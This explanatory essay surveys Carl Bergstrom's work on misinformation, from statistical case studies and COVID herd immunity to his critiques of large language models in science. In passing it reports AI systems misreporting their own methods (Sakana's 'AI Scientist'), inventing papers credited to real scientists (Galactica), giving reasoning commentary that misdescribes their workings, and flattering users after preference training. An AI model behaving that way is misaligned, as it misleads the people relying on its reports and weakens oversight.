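Latour used the term "black box" for equipment and methods that readers cannot realistically inspect. Bergstrom and West imagine a study that uses a statistical test most people have never heard of to support its finding that cat owners earn more than dog owners. Readers can question the finding without understanding the test by asking where the owners came from. If the sample combines New York City, where salaries are high and dogs are hard to keep, with upstate New York, where salaries are lower and dogs more practical, the difference in earnings may have nothing to do with pets. In Bergstrom and West's experience, the fault usually lies in the data that went in or is visible in the results that came out, and only occasionally lies in the technical details.

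*Musicians and mortality*, a case study on the Calling Bullshit course website, applies this method to a graph that spread on social media in March 2015. The graph showed the average age at death of musicians in different genres. For rap and hip-hop it was about 30, half the figure for most other genres. *The Washington Post* quoted the researcher, Dianna Kenny, comparing the danger of such careers with that of war.

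The results alone were reason for suspicion, because the gap was half rather than a more believable 5% or 10%. It arose because the data covered only musicians who had already died. Rap was less than 40 years old, and few popular musicians start their careers in middle age, so hardly any rappers had had time to grow old, and those who had died had died young. Statisticians call this right-censoring, because the data stop before most of the deaths have happened.

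Suppose that in both jazz and rap, one musician in ten dies at 30 and the other nine die at 75. Once a whole generation of jazz musicians has died, their average age at death is 70.5. If no rapper has yet reached 75, rappers' average age at death is 30, even though the two careers are equally dangerous.

Kenny objected to the case study, and the website published her response. She had mentioned the problem in the article that accompanied the graph, and an actuary had checked the corrections in her research. The case study acknowledges the caveat in her article. It also says that her later scholarly paper took reasonable steps to deal with the censoring, and that musicians probably do die at higher rates than the general population. Kenny complained that these concessions came so near the end that many readers would miss them.

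She had a point, and her case shows a limit of the method. Looking at the inputs and outputs is enough to tell that the graph misleads, but finding out how dangerous a musical career is requires the actuarial work inside the box.

The case also shows how a claim changes as people repeat it. *The Washington Post* reported average age at death as life expectancy, which is a different quantity. The same mistake appeared eight years later in the university's own article about the course, where Joseph described the example as a study showing that rap stars have half the life expectancy of country stars.

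### Herd immunity and the runaway train

Bergstrom worked on plans for a hypothetical pandemic in the early 2000s. He recalled in Kupferschmidt (2022), *Studying—and fighting—misinformation should be a top scientific priority, biologist argues*, that he and his colleagues had worried about crowds stopping vaccine trucks and emptying them. Instead, a quarter of American adults were still unvaccinated in March 2022. Bergstrom admitted that efforts to persuade people had gone much worse than most of the planners had imagined.

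COVID-19 reached Washington State in late January 2020, and Bergstrom became a prominent commentator on it, especially on Twitter. That September, *Stanford Magazine*'s *How to Decode Scientific Data* (2020) called him "an interpreter of fallacies". His best-documented intervention is *What Coronavirus Herd Immunity Really Means* (Bergstrom and Dean, 2020), an article he wrote with the biostatistician Natalie Dean, published in *The New York Times* on 1 May 2020. Some people were proposing to let the virus spread until enough of the population was immune. Bergstrom and Dean concluded that there would be "nothing quick or painless" about this. According to the article's subtitle, reproduced in *Riding Herd On SARS-CoV-2* (Torrance, 2020), millions would die if a country tried it without a vaccine.

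Bergstrom and Dean's main argument was that an epidemic shrinks but does not stop once a population passes the herd immunity threshold. Suppose that each infected person would infect three others if nobody were immune. Once two thirds of people are immune, each case leads to only one more, so the threshold is about 67%. In their example, if 100,000 people are infectious at the peak and each infects 0.9 others, there will be another 90,000 infections, and more after those. They compared the epidemic to a runaway train, which keeps rolling for a while after the track begins to slope uphill.

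Epidemiologists call the extra infections overshoot and calculate them with a standard equation. Let z be the share of people who eventually catch the virus. If each case exposes three people at random, the average person is exposed 3z times over the epidemic, and the chance of never being exposed is e^(−3z). That must equal the share who never catch the virus, so 1 − z = e^(−3z), which gives z ≈ 0.94. An unchecked epidemic infects about 94% of the population, 27 percentage points more than the herd immunity threshold. In a country of 330 million people, that is about 90 million infections after herd immunity supposedly protects everyone. Measures that slow the spread reduce the overshoot, because fewer people are infectious when the population reaches the threshold.

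The equation assumes that people mix at random, all have the same number of contacts and do not change their behaviour, and that immunity lasts. Other researchers particularly disputed the assumption of equal contacts. By October 2020, published estimates of the threshold ranged from 10% to 70% or more, according to Hot Air's *The false promise of herd immunity for COVID-19* (2020), a repost of part of a longer article. The low estimates assumed that people with many contacts would catch the virus first, become immune and stop passing it on, which would remove the main routes of transmission early. In the same article, the network scientist Samuel Scarpino objected that this reasoning fails if anybody can become a superspreader.

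Later events mostly supported Bergstrom and Dean's warning. By the spring of 2022, the virus had killed more than a million Americans despite restrictions and vaccines. These deaths don't test the 94% figure, because the United States did not leave the epidemic unchecked, but they are hard to reconcile with the hope that natural immunity would end the epidemic early and with little harm.

In May 2021, *If COVID-19 Herd Immunity Is 'Not Attainable,' Does It Matter?* (Sullum, 2021) relayed a *New York Times* report that the United States would probably never reach herd immunity. Sullum argued that stressing a goal that might be impossible gave people less reason to get vaccinated.

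Hot Air's *How we got herd immunity wrong* (2022), another repost, argues that herd immunity explains why epidemics recede before everyone is infected, and that nobody should have treated it as a threshold for eliminating the virus. Bergstrom and Dean's train analogy implies much the same about the threshold. The disagreement over policy is sharper. The 2022 article concludes that governments should have accepted that they could not stop all infections and concentrated on protecting those at greatest risk, whereas Bergstrom and Dean wanted readers to learn from successes in controlling the virus. Their overshoot argument is relevant to this dispute but doesn't settle it, because it shows how many people an uncontrolled epidemic would infect, but not how well a government could protect vulnerable people while the virus spread.

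### Misinformation from scientists

West and Bergstrom also drew on the pandemic in *Misinformation in and about science*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 12 April 2021. They argued that scientists and universities spread misinformation too, largely because they compete for attention. In a 2021 interview with UW News, they said that researchers now find papers through search engines and recommendation systems, which favour whatever attracts attention, and that this can create weaker versions of the filter bubbles found on social media.

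COVID-19 made such problems worse because people wanted answers before scientists had them. Conspiracy theorists could explain the virus's origin at once, while researchers needed time. Scientists shared papers as preprints, before peer review, and reporters did not always treat them with caution. West and Bergstrom still considered preprints good for science and did not present peer review as a reliable safeguard. One of the most damaging papers of the pandemic appeared in *The Lancet*, a leading peer-reviewed medical journal. It led researchers to cancel clinical trials and later turned out to be fraudulent.

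West and Bergstrom discussed registered reports as one remedy for the publication bias that Bergstrom had modelled in 2016. Under this system, a journal reviews the plan of an experiment and agrees to publish the results whatever they are, so a negative result is as likely to be published as a positive one. The two also wanted the public to learn more about how science works. They insisted that science was not broken, and pointed out that researchers had developed ten vaccines within 15 months.

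### A crisis discipline and its critics

Two months later, Bergstrom and fifteen others co-wrote a broader paper on communication technology with Joseph Bak-Coleman, then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Washington. *Stewardship of global collective behavior* starts from research on how groups such as schools of fish coordinate without a leader. People evolved to share information in small groups, but social media now connect billions of them on platforms that companies design to hold users' attention. Nobody, including the designers, understands well how this changes collective decisions. Complex systems can absorb disturbance for a time and then change suddenly, often irreversibly. As University of Washington (2021) reported, Bak-Coleman and his co-authors concluded that the study of collective behaviour should become a "crisis discipline" like conservation biology, in which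 researchers must advise on urgent problems before they fully understand them.

Kang Hao Cheong and Michael Jones agreed about the danger but not the response. In a letter reproduced by Bownds (2021) in *A debate over stewardship of global collective behavior*, they compared creating the proposed international coalition of experts to setting up a weather bureau while a hurricane is making landfall. They wanted to reduce the scale of social networks immediately, starting locally, and urged scientists to spread that message through every digital channel.

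Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom (2021), in *Reply to Cheong and Jones*, asked whether people had ever voluntarily made any part of social life much smaller. They added that sudden shocks to complex systems can themselves cause collapse. They doubted that scientists speaking together would achieve much, since scientists had already spoken with unusual unity on COVID-19 and had failed to move political leaders or public opinion. In their view, academics should supply knowledge and not attempt large-scale social engineering.

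In his Sydney lecture, Bergstrom said that "stewardship" would in practice mean working out how a platform's design affects the information that spreads on it, then finding ways to pay for platforms that favour accurate information. He said he did not mean censorship. He expected no remedy to work on its own and had put his own effort into education.

Other researchers doubt that there is a crisis of this size. In Undark's podcast *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier debated the question with Sander van der Linden, a social psychologist at Cambridge. Much of the dispute is about cause and effect. Bergstrom is convinced that false claims on social media explain why more Americans weren't vaccinated. But someone who already distrusts the government may refuse a vaccine first and then look for claims that justify the decision. The fact that a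 quarter of adults stayed unvaccinated is consistent with both explanations. Testing them would require comparing otherwise similar people who did and did not see the claims.

Bergstrom said in Sydney that parents come to believe the older myth that vaccines cause autism because the signs of autism appear after the age at which children are vaccinated, and people naturally infer that the first event caused the second. He argues that online networks have sped up the spread of such mistakes, not that they created them.

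The size of the problem also depends on what counts as misinformation, which the National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) describes as a contested category. A count of plainly false stories would miss the graph of musicians' deaths, which used correct figures but gave a false impression. Including hype and misleading statistics, as West and Bergstrom do, takes in far more material but makes the total harder to measure and its effects harder to establish. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors called the consequences of social media "poorly understood". That uncertainty is a good reason to study the platforms, but it only weakly supports West and Bergstrom's statement, made the same year, that misinformation had "reached crisis proportions".

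## How he came to write about AI, and what he argues

Bergstrom's early criticism of machine learning focused on bad data. In November 2016, the engineers Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang reported that software could tell convicted criminals from other men by their faces, with about 90% accuracy. Bergstrom and West responded with *Criminal machine learning*, a case study on the Calling Bullshit website. As with the musicians, they examined where the data came from without analyzing the algorithm. Police had supplied the criminals' ID photographs, while Wu and Zhang had collected the other men's pictures from the internet, where people usually post flattering photographs, so the other men were more likely to be smiling slightly. A smile spreads the corners of the mouth and straightens the upper lip, which would account for two of the three facial differences that Wu and Zhang found. The software may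 have learned to detect smiles, although confirming this would require photographs of both groups from the same source.

Bergstrom began commenting on language models in November 2022, when Meta released Galactica, an LLM trained on scientific text. Meta advertised it as a tool for summarizing papers and solving mathematics problems, but it invented papers, sometimes attributing them to real scientists, and wrote encyclopedia articles about bears in space. CNET reported that Bergstrom called it a "random bullshit generator". Meta took Galactica offline after three days. In February 2023, he wrote in a social media post to Meta, OpenAI and Google that their chatbots were bullshitting, not hallucinating.

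Later in 2023, Bergstrom, West and the linguist Emily Bender wrote the most sceptical of the four perspectives in *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023), which *PNAS* published in 2025. He then wrote a magazine essay on personalised AI with the evolutionary biologist C. Brandon Ogbunu. In February 2025, he and West released a free online course of 18 short lessons, *Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?* They say that LLMs are a dramatic step towards making computing accessible to everyone and will also fill the world with bullshit on an unprecedented scale. He was still presenting the course in 2026. The abstract of his Copenhagen talk, *Modern day oracles or bullshit machines*, describes the course as a humanities course for first-year university students and high school pupils.

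### Why "hallucination" is the wrong word

Computer scientists say that an LLM hallucinates when it invents a reference. In *The Nature of Bullshit*, Bergstrom and West object to the term because a hallucination is a false perception, and an LLM perceives nothing. They add that the word suggests a malfunction, whereas a model produces false references the same way it produces real ones, by generating plausible text. They call the result bullshit because it is generated without regard for whether it is true. They also argue that LLMs worsen the imbalance described by Brandolini's law, which holds that refuting bullshit takes far more effort than producing it. A fake scientific paper that once took an expert a month to write now takes seconds, while refuting it takes as long as before.

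Bergstrom and West's definition of bullshit includes an intention to persuade or to appear authoritative, which is odd to attribute to software. They answer that companies supply the intention by designing LLMs to sound confident. Philosophers disagree about whether intention or process matters at all. *Output first* (2026), a talk on the dispute, contrasts Hicks, Humphries and Slater, who judge an LLM by how it produces text, with Gunkel and Coghlan, who judge the text itself. On the first view, a correct answer can still be bullshit if the LLM produced it without regard for its truth, but on the second it need not be.

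The cognitive scientist Eric Schulz and five colleagues, who wrote the most favourable perspective in Binz and colleagues' paper, raised a more practical objection. Bender, Bergstrom and West had described LLMs as simply models of how word forms are distributed in text. Schulz's group replied that this description leaves out the later training, in which developers use human feedback and worked instructions to shape a model's answers. They said this training turns a model with uninspiring output into one that can combine concepts and criticise its own work.

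Bergstrom and West added a discussion of training on human feedback to their first lesson in April 2026, according to the *Changelog* of *Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?*. They argue that because people like praise and agreement, a model trained on their preferences learns to flatter them. This is compatible with the more favourable account of human feedback, because the same training can make a model both more capable and more sycophantic.

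Schulz's group also compared LLMs to knowledgeable research assistants, who do excellent work but make mistakes that a supervisor must catch. Bender, Bergstrom and West rejected the comparison because people can take responsibility for their mistakes and learn from them, while a tool merely produces errors. Still, both groups hold the human authors responsible for everything in a paper and tell them to check what the machine produces. They differ over how often the checking is worth the trouble. Bender, Bergstrom and West pointed out in 2023 that nobody had published a study of how long checking takes or how well researchers do it under pressure.

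### The uses he accepts

Bergstrom's advice on when to use an LLM also depends on checking. In *Poisonous Mushrooms and Doggie Passports*, he and West conclude that LLMs are useful when the stakes are low and the answer is easy and safe to check. A traveller who asks what papers a dog needs to enter Canada can follow the model's links to the Canadian government's website and see whether the answer was right. But error-ridden guides to wild mushrooms, written by AI, have appeared on Amazon, and a reader who trusts one may discover a mistake only after being hospitalised.

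By that standard, they recommend LLMs for rephrasing an awkward sentence, recalling a forgotten title and writing short pieces of code that the user can read and understand. They also see great value in predictive text for speech recognition and for people with disabilities. In 2012 they watched Stephen Hawking take several minutes to compose each two-sentence answer to an audience. A modern model could have made this much faster.

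In *Teaching with Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?*, Bergstrom and West also consider whether a piece of writing needs to be authentic. They would let an LLM write an appeal against a parking ticket but not a child's fan letter. A student's letter asking a professor about an internship falls in between, because an LLM can show the student how such letters usually look but can't supply the student's reasons for wanting the internship. Since January 2026, the course has also recommended LLMs for navigating large corporate and government websites.

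### Logic and the mathematics of October 2026

Bergstrom and West originally wrote in the course that LLMs "don't engage in logical reasoning". They withdrew the claim on 13 February 2025, after readers pointed out that newer models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, arguably do reason. They wrote in the changelog that they were not eager to keep defending it, and replaced it with the claim that LLMs do not reason the way people do. The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit also criticised the course that year.

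Bergstrom and West did not apply the correction to the other lessons. In August 2026, *The Nature of Bullshit* still described LLMs as having "no rules of logic", and *The AI Scientist* also states that LLMs don't reason.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported that month, in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, that the company had withdrawn three of them over a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules.

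These results are very hard to reconcile with "no rules of logic" as a description of what LLMs can do. Lean's rules alone cannot explain them, because Lean tests the text the model proposes but cannot turn a bad proof into a good one. The model has to find a long series of valid steps, and a system with no grasp of logical structure would almost never do so. A defender of the phrase could still maintain that the model contains no explicit rules and reasons differently from a mathematician. That claim is close to the wording Bergstrom and West adopted in February 2025, but it is much weaker and gives little guidance about which problems a model will fail to solve.

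In the perspective he wrote with Bender, Bergstrom accepted LLMs for grammar checking, transcription and translation, including generating code, but doubted that they would work well for most tasks in which scientists and machines work together. He expected scientists to use a collection of smaller models instead, each built and tested for one purpose. Schulz's group replied that people adopt LLMs precisely because one tool can do many jobs, which saves the time of building and learning a new one for each.

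In mathematics, events have favoured Schulz's group. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI had given one model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The introduction to Binz and colleagues also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who predicted in 2023 that the AI of 2026, combined with tools such as proof checkers, would be a trustworthy co-author. His forecast was much more accurate than those of the sceptics.

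Mathematics is only one field, and it suits machines unusually well because a proof can be checked without an experiment. In *The AI Scientist*, Bergstrom and West give the work of their colleague David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, as their example of AI that transforms science. His group used a specialised model to design new proteins, then made them in the laboratory to see whether the model was right. Bergstrom and West call that verification step critical. Lean does the checking in mathematics, so the October results fit their rule about checkable answers even though they contradict the course's claim about logic. A defender could reasonably add that success on checkable problems is weaker evidence of a model's reliability where no quick check exists.

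Bergstrom and West warned in their teaching guide that some of what they wrote in early 2025 would prove incorrect within a year or two. In April 2025 they also praised an OpenAI model's ability to work out where a photograph was taken, and reported that it usually beat them at a game that tests the same skill. That September they accepted that LLMs can, at least in five-minute sessions with non-expert judges, pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human.

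Their central view has not changed. In July 2025, citing an admission by Anthropic, they called the running commentary some models give on their own reasoning a classic example of bullshit, because it does not accurately describe what the machine is doing. In August 2026, they still wrote that an LLM is not the sort of agent that can have thoughts. The latest revision in the changelog is dated 15 September 2026, three weeks before OpenAI released the mathematics.

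### Writing, reviewing and thinking

Bergstrom's second argument is about the purpose of science and depends less on what AI can do. In 2024 the company Sakana AI announced an "AI Scientist" that could generate ideas, run experiments, and write and review papers for about $15 each. Bergstrom and West objected that the system misreported its own methods, but they also wrote in *The AI Scientist* that the approach would be misguided even if its papers were rigorous. They argued that science exists to produce human understanding, and that papers are only the means by which scientists share it, not the end product, as televisions are for a television factory.

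Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman, who wrote another of the *PNAS* perspectives, reached a similar conclusion from a much more optimistic view of AI. They wanted people to keep deciding which problems science should work on, and to keep human understanding as its goal, however capable machines became. Schulz's group, however, saw no reason to stop an AI system from choosing topics if it had a record of choosing fruitful ones and followed ethical and legal rules. The October manuscripts make this disagreement more pressing. A correct proof that nobody understands is still a result that engineers or other mathematicians may be able to use. Whether it counts as scientific progress depends on whether the aim is to know that something is true or to understand why.

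Bender, Bergstrom and West also argued that writing papers is part of research, rather than drudgery that keeps people from it, because scientists form and refine their ideas as they write. In their view, science needed no new prohibitions because existing plagiarism rules already forbid having an LLM write a first draft, since nobody can trace where its words came from. Schulz's group disclosed in the same article that GPT-4 had written the first draft of their perspective from meeting notes.

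A third group, led by Marco Marelli, considered LLMs largely beneficial as editing tools because they save time and reduce the disadvantage of scientists who are not native English speakers. Bergstrom accepts using LLMs to proofread and rephrase, but objects to using them to compose text. The group's argument is a good objection to a ban on machine-assisted prose, but he does not propose one.

According to Bender, Bergstrom and West, readers also lose something when an LLM writes a paper's introduction. When scientists write their own account of earlier research, readers have some assurance that they know the field, which an LLM's account doesn't provide. The reasoning resembles Bergstrom's work on costly signals, since a literature review is evidence of knowledge partly because it is hard to write without any, but the three don't make that comparison. In the course, Bergstrom instead draws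 links to his work on bullshit, through its definition and Brandolini's law. The biography accompanying his Copenhagen talk placed his research on information in genomes alongside misinformation from generative AI.

He applied the argument to peer review in *Nature* in March 2025. One study had found signs that LLMs had substantially modified 7% to 17% of reviews submitted to AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. Dritjon Gruda, who studies organizational behaviour, had recommended using an LLM to rephrase a reviewer's notes, as long as it did not write the whole review. According to Mind Matters' *AI Peer Review Called “Inevitable” by Some, “Disaster” by Others* (2025), Bergstrom replied that "writing is thinking" and that having an LLM synthesize superficial notes "falls far, far short" of an adequate review.

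Bergstrom and Joe Bak-Coleman extended the point in a *Nature* essay that year. They wrote that each time scientists hand a task to AI, they make "a tacit admission that the work is not worth doing by the scientist". Bergstrom and Bak-Coleman did not object to automating bibliographies, but they expected researchers under time pressure to hand over more and more tasks. This would save researchers time but take away chances to think about science and develop as researchers.

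Mind Matters asked in response how much original thought goes into peer review anyway. Schulz's group cited a study in which 57% of users found GPT-4's feedback on papers helpful or very helpful, and 82% found it more beneficial than feedback from at least some human reviewers. This is evidence that machine comments can help authors, but it doesn't test Bergstrom's claim about what happens to the reviewer's own judgement. Still, it is fair to compare machine reviews with those that tired, overloaded scientists write, and his model with Gross gives reasons to expect many of those to be poor. He and Gross are also more cautious about machine review in their paper than he was in his comments in *Nature*.

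### A picture of the world for each person

The third argument concerns what people read. In Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*, Bergstrom and Ogbunu discuss Apple Intelligence, which Apple was releasing in test form in October 2024, and similar projects at OpenAI and Google. They expect each person to have an AI model that learns what they know, like and value, then finds and rewrites information to suit them. The title refers to a 1998 film about a man who does not know that his whole life is a television show.

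Social media already select different stories for different people, but two users who see the same article can still discuss it. LLMs make text so cheaply that a company never has to show two people the same article. Bergstrom and Ogbunu imagine a fan of Ohio State's college football team who receives articles and podcasts made for him alone, including invented scandals about a rival team. His picture of the sport would no longer match anyone else's, even other Ohio State fans'. They fear that if the same happened in politics, a society could no longer make good collective decisions. Companies would also have reason to tailor the information to sell things, regardless of the user's interests.

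The course version, *Your Own Private Truman Show*, adds that agreeable chatbots will confirm people's mistakes and make them less tolerant of contradiction. Bergstrom and West also concede in it that personalised AI may not catch on, because people may want something written by a human.

Bergstrom and Ogbunu move quickly from personalised presentation to personalised facts. A model could explain a new law differently to a farmer and a lawyer while giving both the same facts. The harm they describe requires models to mislead people in different directions, which flattery and advertising could encourage but do not make inevitable. The *PNAS* perspective contains a nearly opposite worry, that if scientists everywhere rely on one or a few LLMs, they will receive similar hypotheses and lose the variety of a large community. Both could happen, for instance if models gave similar answers to scientific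 questions and tailored ones about politics. Neither essay presents data on whether LLMs make people's beliefs more or less alike.

The next lesson, *Democracy*, starts with an event from 2017, before chatbots, when the US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. Bots had sent most of them. Bergstrom and West argue that fake messages can disrupt communication between voters and their representatives, and that the United States is unusually vulnerable to this. Its members of Congress represent more people than legislators in any other democracy except India, so few voters can speak to them in person.

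They use "existential risk" in this lesson too, for the danger to democracy if false text fills the internet and later models are trained on it. Bergstrom has made no known statement on whether AI could threaten human survival. He also doesn't set out a position in these essays and lessons on how governments should regulate AI or on the general problem of alignment, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. His criticism of "personalised alignment" concerns only models that adapt to individual users. In the course, he and West ask students whether any guardrails could allow such models without fracturing a society's shared understanding, and leave the question open.
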